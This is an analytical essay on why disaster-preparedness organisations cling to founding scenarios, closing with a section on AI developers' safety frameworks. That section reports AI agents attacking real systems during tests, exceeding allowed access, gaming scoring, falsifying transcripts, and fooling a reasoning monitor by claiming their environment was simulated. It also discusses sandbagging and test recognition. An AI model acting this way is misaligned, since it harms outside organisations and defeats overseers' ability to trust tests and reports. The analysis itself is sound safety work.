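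Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues (2021), who found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, which may be an earlier report of the same Brazilian work. One or two failures do not outweigh two meta-analyses, and Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias with both of the usual experimental designs. But the size of the bias clearly varies, so readers of an inquiry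 report should expect some exaggeration, though they can't correct for it by a standard amount.

### What reduces it

Warning people about hindsight bias mostly fails to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge tell some of their jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of ways the flood might not have happened. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

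Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, are more hopeful about having people explain how the outcome could have been different. In one study, physicians who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias, though they still showed some. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that their own instruction failed because jurors only had to imagine alternatives, not state them. Roese and Vohs advise asking for only two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a sixth may conclude that the real outcome was bound to happen.

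The warning may also work better if it comes earlier. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave it to half of 132 people before they read about a case. Those people estimated the chance of injury at 41.9% on average, and the rest at 56.0%. Everyone in the study knew that an injury had happened, so we can't tell whether 41.9% was about right, still too high or too low.

Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, compared three remedies for hindsight bias in a series of experiments with 2,043 people. The most effective was having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. They also report that most people judge a lucky and an unlucky person alike when they see both cases side by side. An inquiry can sometimes apply these methods by finding a risk estimate made before the disaster or by comparing the organisation with a similar one that escaped.

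### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the United States was surprised in December 1941 even though it had been reading Japan's diplomatic codes. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she writes, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

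In September 1941, Tokyo divided Pearl Harbor into five areas and asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the ships in each. In hindsight the message looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships at Manila, Panama and other ports at the time, and American officers could read the message as a way to make the reports more orderly.

Suppose an office receives 5,000 warnings in a year, and 20 of them concern an attack that then happens. Before the attack, a warning picked at random has a 0.4% chance of being one of the 20. Afterwards, an investigator searches the files for the target's name and finds 25 documents, including all 20. Four in five of those documents are signals, so it seems incredible that anyone missed them. But if each warning takes two days to check, checking all 5,000 would have kept about 45 analysts busy for a year.

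In 1991 David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disputed this account of Pearl Harbor. He argued that American intelligence had collected nothing that pointed to an attack there, so there was no signal for the noise to hide. The disagreement matters in practice because better sorting of intelligence helps only if agencies have already collected the evidence. Wohlstetter advised making plans that work without certainty, which is sensible on either view.

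### What a collection of failures cannot tell you

An investigator who studies only failed preparedness regimes can overestimate how much ignoring warnings contributed to failure. Suppose 80% of the failed regimes had ignored a warning, but so had 70% of the regimes that never failed.

Suppose that out of 10,000 regimes, 200 (2%) eventually fail. Suppose also that 160 of the regimes that failed had ignored a warning, and that 6,860 of the 9,800 that never failed had ignored one too. In total, 7,020 regimes ignored a warning, and 160 of them (about 2.3%) failed. Learning that a regime has ignored a warning should therefore raise our estimate of its chance of failure only from 2% to about 2.3%.

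Choosing cases because they failed is called selection on the outcome, and it hides the 70%. The table shows how much depends on that missing figure:

| Regimes that never failed but had ignored a warning | Chance of failure after ignoring a warning | Chance of failure otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 3.9% |

Someone who studies only failures finds the same 80% in every row, even the last, where the regimes that ignored warnings were safer. In the middle row, ignoring a warning still goes with a risk about 1.7 times as high, so the finding has some value. But a difference between 80% and 70% could also come from how thoroughly people searched for warnings. After a disaster, investigators with legal powers search every file for a forgotten memo, while hardly anyone searches the files of an organisation where nothing happened.

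A single failure can still be good evidence of how something went wrong. Investigators don't need a comparison group to establish that water in a basement stopped the generators there. One case is also enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. But we can't learn from failures alone how often a narrow scenario or an ignored warning leads to disaster.

### The regimes nobody studies

Many regimes with narrow scenarios have never faced an event their scenarios left out. If the thunderstorm that defeats the town's flood wall has a 1% chance of happening each year, the town has a 61% chance of getting through fifty years without one. Throughout those years it would look well prepared, and historians would have no failure to study.

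Other narrow regimes work because the event they were built for is the one that happens. Airline crews who cooperated with hijackers brought many passengers home, but a collection of famous failures lists that policy as one failure and omits its successes.

Successful prevention is even harder to see, because it leaves nothing to investigate. Officials who stop an outbreak at fifty cases may face complaints that they overreacted to so few cases.

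### The Year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits, so in 2000 they would read 00 as 1900. A pension program might calculate that someone born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing such programs, at a worldwide cost commonly estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

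People in computing often cite this as a success that the public mistook for a false alarm. They can point to tests run before the date. Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, said that when the company set the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the effort to fix the Y2K bug was wasted, since countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. In his view, others could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Most cases of successful prevention lack this kind of comparison, so it deserves some weight.

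The comparison is imperfect, however, because countries that started late used software that American suppliers had already repaired, and many depended less on computers. Waiting for a failure also works only if somebody notices it. From early 2000 until May, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome because its computer miscalculated their ages.

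Repairs to the systems that run banks, hospitals and power grids were probably worthwhile, but some of the spending on minor equipment probably wasn't. The quiet January doesn't show how much of the money went to each. The test records could show more if someone sorted the faults by how much harm they would have done, how soon staff would have noticed them and what a later repair would have cost.

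### Reading a failure case

Documents from before the event, including exercise records, are the safest place to start. Hindsight can still affect which ones an investigator quotes, so it helps to check what else was in the file and what else the same people had warned of.

A reader should also look for similar organisations that faced the same danger, whether or not they came through it well. Someone also has to work out what it would have cost to act on every equally credible warning. Suppose officials had twenty such warnings, each about a different danger, and each precaution cost £5 million. To be sure of acting on the right warning, they would have had to act on all twenty, at a cost of £100 million. That would be worth spending to prevent a £1 billion disaster, but not a £50 million one.

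The criticism of TEPCO over Fukushima holds up fairly well against both problems. The company's 2008 tsunami estimate predates the disaster, and Onagawa and the other plants that stayed safe serve as matched cases, although there are only a few of them and the waves that reached them differed in height. It is less clear what else was competing for managers' attention. An earthquake in 2007 had damaged another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and shut down all seven of its reactors, so managers had an urgent reason to spend on earthquake protection. It is still fair to blame them for going more than two years without adding modest precautions such as watertight doors, but not for failing to predict the wave that came.

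The case against the US aviation authorities is weaker. The FAA had described the possibility of a suicide hijacking in writing before discounting it, so it isn't hindsight to say the possibility was known. Matched cases help little. On 6 September 1970, Palestinian hijackers attacked four airliners. The pilot of the Israeli one put it into a dive and guards overpowered the hijackers, while the other three crews gave in and all their passengers survived. Resisting and complying both worked, but these hijackers wanted to bargain. The mass of other threat reports also weakens the claim that officials should have expected the attack itself. Their failure to write separate instructions for violent hijackers is still hard to excuse, because it would have taken little effort.

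## Organisational studies of why founding scenarios persist

The FAA's analysts had written about a suicide hijacking, and TEPCO's managers had seen a calculation of a much higher wave, but both organisations kept planning for the event they already had in mind. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why organisations do this. Four of them, Barry Turner, Lee Clarke, Diane Vaughan and Andrew Lakoff, used different kinds of records and reached different explanations.

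### Turner and the warnings nobody put together

Turner read the reports of public inquiries into accidents and disasters in Britain over an eleven-year period. He compared three of them in a 1976 article and set out a general theory in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). According to *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, the theory begins with people who share beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs pile up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Eventually something shows that the beliefs are wrong, and the disaster follows. People improvise a rescue and later revise their beliefs.

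One of his three cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. AGU (2016), a post on the American Geophysical Union's blog, quotes the official tribunal on an earlier slide at Aberfan in 1944, when waste from another tip travelled about 500 metres. A coal company had also written a memorandum on the danger, which the tribunal called "full of common-sense", but it lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. The coal industry had detailed rules for dangers underground but no general policy on keeping its tips stable, so nobody was responsible for connecting the earlier slide with the memorandum.

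Turner thought that organisation itself produces some of this blindness. He wrote that people can work together only if they agree to "neglect the same kinds of consideration". This describes American aviation security before 2001 well, when analysts, screeners and crews all neglected the possibility of a hijacker who wanted to die. Turner also observed that powerful groups decide which hazards count and can ignore complaints from outsiders. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* lists several reasons why warnings go unused, including that the information fits no existing category. British officials had categories for influenza pandemics and for small outbreaks of other diseases, but none for a large outbreak of a disease other than influenza.

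The theory's weakness is that investigators can identify what was incubating only after a disaster. Most large organisations have forgotten memos, including those that never have a disaster. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technology, criticised accident investigations in general for selecting cases by their outcome in this way.

### Clarke's plans that could not work

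In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had ever managed successfully, such as a nuclear war, a reactor meltdown near a crowded city or a huge oil spill. He called many of these plans "fantasy documents", which had no chance of succeeding but reassured the public and the organisations that wrote them.

In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) counts about a dozen cases. In one, the US Postal Service planned for nuclear war by deciding who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Members of a congressional committee that examined the plan in the early 1980s asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

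Planners produce such documents partly by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. An electricity company that has repaired its lines after many storms uses its storm plan as the template for a reactor accident plan. But the storm plan depends on emergency workers turning up, and after a reactor accident some of them might leave to look after their families. Clarke attributes such plans to disputes among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters over whether a dangerous plant may operate, rather than to a few cynical executives. A written plan often settles these disputes.

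Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke never decides whether these documents have no effect or make things worse by reducing vigilance, and Guillén suspects the latter. The British SARS plan gives this suspicion some support, because anyone who asked about coronaviruses could be told that a plan existed. Officials cited it for eleven years, but the Covid-19 Inquiry never managed to obtain it. Clarke also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so he is not arguing against planning in general.

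### Vaughan and the damage that became normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and NASA seemed a typical case. She changed her mind after reading the records.

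In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan reconstructs the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to the Challenger accident. She used more than 200,000 original documents from NASA and its contractors, over 9,000 pages of legal depositions, and interviews. She found that managers whom the presidential commission had accused of breaking rules had followed them.

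Engineers at first predicted that the space shuttle's boosters would not be damaged in flight. When damage appeared, they treated it as an increased risk, looked for a cause specific to that flight, fixed it, and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. Most of the following flights had no damage. When worse damage appeared, engineers judged it against what they had already accepted. If each review accepts damage 20% worse than the last accepted case, five reviews will accept about two and a half times the original damage, although no single review approved a large increase. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance.

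The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Thirty-four people discussed the advice on a conference call. Morton Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off at 36°F. Columbia Magazine reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA. In Vaughan's own account, they had the data, but nobody had plotted temperature against damage for every flight. Two investigators did so after the accident and found a clear relationship.

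Vaughan's conclusion that the Challenger disaster resulted from a mistake and not misconduct is convincing on whether people followed the rules. Their motives are harder to establish, because a manager can follow every procedure and still favour keeping to the schedule. Vaughan accepts that pressure to launch influenced both engineers and managers, mostly without their noticing. The FAA's assumption stayed the same for twenty years, whereas NASA kept the official label "Acceptable Risk" but applied it to increasing damage.

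### Lakoff and the move from nuclear war to influenza

*Preparedness Indicators* (Lakoff, 2022) traces American pandemic planning to a small Cold War agency, the Office of Defense Mobilization. In 1957 the agency circulated Plan D-Minus, a classified plan for the aftermath of a nuclear attack, with dozens of pages of tables showing which department would do what and when. Officials used exercises to test themselves against the plan. In 1964 the government extended this approach to any threat to national security.

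Public health took up scenario planning later. In the late 1990s, officials who feared biological weapons created a national stockpile of medical supplies. After SARS and the spread of bird flu, they added antiviral drugs and equipment for a respiratory epidemic. Planners changed the scenario several times but kept much the same method.

In an interview with Gilman (2020), in *Unprepared*, Lakoff said that preparedness assumes that the event may be unpreventable, so planners concentrate on being ready for it. This might help explain why the British planned to cope with a pandemic and hardly considered stopping one. It can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea also prepared in advance but used its preparations for containment. Lakoff also suggested that the World Health Organization had used SARS as its model in January 2020, which would explain why it recommended containment. If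 so, the WHO and the British government approached the same virus in opposite ways because they modelled it on different earlier diseases.

### How a scenario becomes hard to change

Seven mechanisms recur in these studies and in the official inquiries. Each has at least one documented instance, but nobody has measured how much any of them contributes.

People come to depend on money spent preparing for one scenario. In the mid-2000s American agencies stockpiled antivirals, paid local health departments to prepare for a pandemic and greatly increased research on influenza viruses. Anyone who then proposed preparing for a different disease would have had to compete with existing laboratories and grants. An outsider can estimate the strength of this effect by asking how much of the budget would be useless in a different kind of disaster. The effect slows change more than it prevents it, since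 the American stockpile began as a defence against biological weapons and was later expanded to cover influenza.

Expert committees tend to recruit specialists in the hazard they were set up for, and officials bring them questions about that hazard. The British government's pandemic modellers belonged to the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling until 2022, when "Infections" replaced "Influenza" in its name. The members' specialisms are a better sign of a committee's focus than its name. In 2014 the government replaced another influenza committee with one covering all new respiratory viruses, but the 2011 influenza pandemic strategy stayed in force.

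Rules for screening risks can remove a scenario before anyone argues about it. In the British assessment, the rule that let influenza represent all pandemics mattered more than the cut-off for likelihood, which in 2019 was a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. The cut-off can't have excluded a coronavirus pandemic, because if a coronavirus caused the pandemic of 1889, one such event in 130 years implies a chance hundreds of times higher. A reviewer should ask for the list of rejected scenarios and the rule that removed each one, since the lack of a list probably means that nobody debated them.

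A measure of success can share the scenario's premise. Lakoff describes how the Global Health Security Index grew out of an international programme to detect outbreaks early and respond rapidly. The United States had done much to start and fund the programme, and it then ranked first on the index, which measured the abilities the programme valued. In February 2020 President Trump cited the ranking to reassure the public. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke (2022), in *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, write that governments use good scores to deflect blame. Anyone relying on such a score should check whether it could fall if the scenario were wrong.

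Copying a risk assessment makes one judgment look like several. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all used the UK's risk assessment method, and Northern Ireland did not update its version between 2013 and the pandemic. Scotland has about 8% of the UK's population, so if every casualty figure in a Scottish assessment is 8% of the UK figure, somebody has scaled the numbers by population without examining conditions in Scotland. Irrelevant details are another sign of copying. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, members of Congress found that several oil companies' plans for the Gulf included measures to protect walruses, which do not live there.

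Regulators often know only what the regulated organisation tells them. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and NASA's safety reviewers relied on briefings from the engineers responsible for each component. They questioned the analysis aggressively, but they could question only what the engineers presented. Japan's nuclear regulator did less, since it did not check TEPCO's tsunami calculations itself. It helps to ask which important figures the regulator's own staff could recalculate.

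Finally, an organisation may demand more evidence from people who doubt its scenario than from people who accept it. Masao Yoshida, who headed TEPCO's nuclear asset management department in 2008, told government investigators that academics could say a great earthquake off Fukushima was possible, but that this was not "the level of properly designing things". Nobody had to show to the same standard that such an earthquake was impossible. The Challenger engineers faced a similar demand, and several said afterwards, "we didn't have the data to convince NASA". An outsider can check for this by comparing the evidence needed to change the scenario with the evidence that established it.

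### The case for keeping one scenario

A simpler explanation is that organisations concentrate on one scenario because they lack the resources to prepare for more. Many of the people involved gave this reason. Mark Drakeford, then first minister of Wales, told Hallett that it was "sensible" for Wales to rely on the UK government's expertise and capacity. Northern Ireland's health department had warned in its risk register that it might be unable to respond to an emergency, and the Inquiry heard that it lacked the resources to do enough about that risk.

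A 2018 briefing for the British health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the worst-case toll at 750,000 deaths. That is an average of 22,500 deaths a year. Suppose another kind of pandemic were just as deadly but had a 0.8% chance a year, for an average of 6,000 deaths. Suppose also that the first £50 million spent on preparing for either would prevent 20% of its deaths, and the next £50 million another 5%.

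| Use of the money | Deaths prevented per year, on average |
|---|---|
| First £50 million on influenza | 4,500 |
| Second £50 million on influenza | 1,125 |
| First £50 million on the other disease | 1,200 |

With £50 million, officials should prepare only for influenza. With £100 million, splitting the money is slightly better, but if the second £50 million spent on influenza prevented 6% of deaths instead of 5%, they should spend everything on influenza. So a planner could take the other disease seriously and still be right to spend nothing on it. The 750,000 deaths were a worst case, so the totals are too high, but the comparison depends only on the ratios.

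The two explanations also overlap. Vaughan draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or settling for a good enough option because there is too little time and information to find the best one. An organisation may adopt a single scenario for that reason and then keep it out of habit after its budget has grown.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If founding scenarios persist because organisations are short of money, those organisations should reject expensive precautions and accept cheap ones. The British health department suspended its project on quarantine in East Asia after reviewing its workload, which is consistent with a shortage of staff. But nobody wrote the short briefing on South Korea that Exercise Alice had called for, TEPCO did not fit watertight doors, and the FAA did not add instructions about violent hijackers. These precautions would have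 cost little, so a shortage of money does not explain their absence well. However, each may have been one of hundreds that would have been expensive together, so a fair test would also need a list of the cheap precautions each organisation did adopt.

Files from before the disaster could also help, because officials who had considered a second scenario and found it too expensive would probably have left a costing, or at least a note of the discussion. Katharine Hammond's testimony that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat lacked the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios came after Covid-19, so a costing from 2016 would be much stronger evidence.

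Researchers could also look at how organisations respond when circumstances change. A planner dividing scarce money should move some of it when the estimate of a risk rises sharply. TEPCO's estimate of the highest wave at the site nearly tripled in 2008, but the company left its defences unchanged. When the budget grows, such a planner should eventually start preparing for a second scenario, whereas an entrenched organisation will buy more of the same. Researchers could check this against the budgets of several dozen agencies, including ones that never had a disaster, but none of the four sociologists did.

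On the present evidence, limited resources are a good explanation for why one scenario gets most of the money, but not for why organisations neglect inexpensive checks on whether it is the right one.

### What organisations learn from a disaster

Turner expected people to revise their beliefs after a disaster, but he saw a problem in how they do it. Before a disaster, the danger is a confused set of possibilities. An inquiry turns it into a well-defined problem and makes recommendations, which the organisation can adopt without getting better at noticing the next ill-defined danger.

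Even an inquiry's recommendations may not last. In March 1946, 33 people died in a crush at a football match in Bolton, England. JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong* recounts that an inquiry criticised the police and ground officials for not realising the significance of the crowd building up outside, and made many recommendations. Forty-three years later, a crowd built up outside the Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield. The police opened a gate to relieve the pressure, people poured into enclosures that were already full, and 97 died.

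Researchers disagree about how typical this is. In *Disasters as Agents of Social Change in Recovery and Reconstruction* (2000), Passerini found some studies in which political, economic and social change was unlikely after disasters, some in which it was frequent, and others in which it varied between groups of people. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai reported more encouraging results in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a statistical study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. These organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The study also includes successful launches, so it avoids the usual problem of looking only at disasters. But rocket operators may launch several times a year and quickly see whether a change has worked, while pandemic planners may not find out during their careers.

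NASA learned only part of the lesson of Challenger. It redesigned the booster joints, and they did not cause another disaster. But foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the craft, and managers came to treat this as routine because the shuttles kept coming home. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Vaughan later attended a lunch at NASA where a woman told her in tears that she couldn't believe they had done this again.

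Fear of blame can also limit what an organisation admits. In June 2012 TEPCO reported that its employees could not possibly have imagined a tsunami like the one in March 2011. According to Okuyama, Takafumi Anegawa, a manager who thought the report far too weak, began writing a more critical account on his own initiative. The corporate affairs and planning departments fiercely opposed it because admitting that the accident was partly man-made might hurt former executives in court. TEPCO published his version in March 2013, but it still left out that managers had put off the tsunami defences in 2008.

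Disasters do change preparedness regimes, but new scenarios and redesigned parts are easier to find than new ways of questioning scenarios. The British government now plans for a coronavirus pandemic as well as influenza, just as American planners who had prepared for biological weapons added influenza. Japan went further after Fukushima by requiring existing nuclear plants to meet new standards as knowledge improves, although Chubu's falsified earthquake data show that this rule depends on operators reporting their data honestly. The best sign of deeper reform would be an organisation that has since changed an important assumption without another disaster forcing it to.

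## What the evidence offers to the assessment of AI safety measures

AI developers have begun to prepare for disasters that have never happened, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon that kills thousands. Health planners could study SARS and nuclear engineers could study a Chilean tsunami, but AI developers have to rely more on imagination. But they publish part of their plans, and outsiders have started to review them, so people can look for weak assumptions before a disaster.

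### How the developers' frameworks work

A developer begins with threat models, which state what could cause harm, by what route and under what conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI tests what its models can do in each area and compares the results with two thresholds. If a model reaches the lower threshold, High, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests. At the higher threshold, Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) reported that the framework was still the foundation of its approach in May.

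Thresholds define in advance when a model needs expensive safeguards, which lets a developer postpone them until then. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. This wording puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe, whereas at TEPCO the burden fell on those who thought a great earthquake was possible.

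Anthropic's policy used to work in much the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally matched each level of capability with safeguards, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, centres on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, in which the company argues for its estimate of how large each danger is. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that version 3 abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helped Joffre in 1914 once his main assumption had failed, but a company with a product to sell can also use it to relax its standards.

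### Six questions about a safety measure

The failures in other fields suggest some questions that people can ask about a measure without knowing what the next disaster will be.

| Question | A case where the answer mattered |
|---|---|
| What scenario did the designers have in mind? | British contact tracing, which suited a few hundred cases |
| Which parts work only in that scenario? | The upstream gauge and siren in the town with the flood wall, but not its shelters |
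| Do the backups depend on the same premise? | The generators in the basements at Fukushima Daiichi |
| Does the measure of success depend on it too? | Backtests of value-at-risk during calm years |
| What would make the measure fail? | Rising interest rates at Silicon Valley Bank |
| Would it then be useless, or harmful? | The locked cockpit door on Germanwings Flight 9525 |

Since most of these cases are known failures, the questions can show how a measure might fail, but not how likely that is.

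### The scenario behind a capability threshold

Capability tests that trigger safeguards suit a scenario in which a model's dangerous abilities grow slowly enough for periodic tests to catch them, the model does its best on those tests, and the developer then has time to add safeguards. In this scenario, most of the danger comes after release, when outsiders can use the model.

Anthropic's assessment of automated research shows how an assumed scenario can be too narrow. In February 2026 the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disagreed that the evidence was adequate. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's case missed the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. If AI did nine tenths of a project almost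 instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go about ten times as fast without being fully automated.

Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. This is a rare case of an organisation revising an important assumption without a disaster prompting it, though it doesn't show that the new threshold is right. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

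A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, as models now complete nearly everything in them. A model that scores 98% may be barely able to do the hardest task or capable of much harder ones, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Similarly, a tide gauge that stops at five metres can't measure the height of a larger tsunami.

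A threshold also covers only the dangers on the developer's list. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Nobody can set a threshold without a measurement, but a danger that nobody can measure may be just as serious. OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities for further research, which in 2025 included undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly on tests. Models that did either could make the thresholds ineffective for every danger on the main list.

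Some protections depend less on having listed the right scenarios. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft helps whether a thief wants to attack computers or make a pathogen, while testing the model's biological knowledge helps only with the pathogen.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that use computer tools on their own. Its designers intended each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Faults in the test had left many agents with impossible tasks, and these agents were looking for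 ways to fool the scoring.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is standard practice for finding out what a model can do without them. This is sensible in a closed environment, but this one was connected to the internet, so a model instructed to break into computers worked for 10 hours or more without its usual restrictions. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Switching off the safeguards was therefore harmful when the assumption of a closed environment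 failed, much like the flood wall that trapped rainwater.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, relying on the model to stay within the task rather than on isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a test of only three runs would have had about an even chance of finding no such actions. If a model misbehaved in one run in a thousand, a test of 43 runs would miss it about 96% of the time.

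Not all of Anthropic's backups shared the weakness. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A simple check on whether the machine could reach the internet would not have depended on what the model wrote.

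The scores and records from a test can also become unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents also pooled their work and achieved results that none could have reached alone. A score from such a test doesn't measure what one agent can do, and testing agents in isolation may understate what they can do together.

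Anthropic acknowledges that it had no warning from its pre-release tests of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It has now added one, and expects that other gaps remain. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

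The lower figure would be reassuring if the newer models behaved equally well outside tests. Both newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests. Test results alone cannot settle this, just as preparedness scores before Covid-19 could not show how countries would act in a pandemic.

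None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide their actions. It believes proper isolation would have prevented all four, and it may be right. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

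### What would break the thresholds

A reverse stress test of the thresholds would look for ways a model could pass every test and still cause a catastrophe. Anthropic names several in the limitations section of its August report. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, or they might suddenly gain dangerous abilities as developers make them larger.

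The harm might also come by a route that nobody had considered. Anthropic argues that misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, poses a low risk. Its argument includes the explicit claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating the claim is better than leaving it implicit, because a reviewer can then look for a counterexample. The FAA left implicit its assumption that a hijacked plane's own pilot would be flying it.

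Even a threshold that works perfectly could trigger a safeguard that fails. The commentary on Anthropic's August report describes a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's document for including little about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. This problem should be easier to fix than the others, because a developer can regularly test its own filters with requests they ought to block.

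In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training in good behaviour. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

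If they are right, developers are steadily removing their own main protection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but suppose models would become dangerous once they could handle tasks three times as long as they can now. At that pace, they would reach that point in less than six months. METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared in November, almost four months later.

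### Evaluators and bank supervisors

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company can revoke.

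Evaluators' own reports support part of this criticism. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

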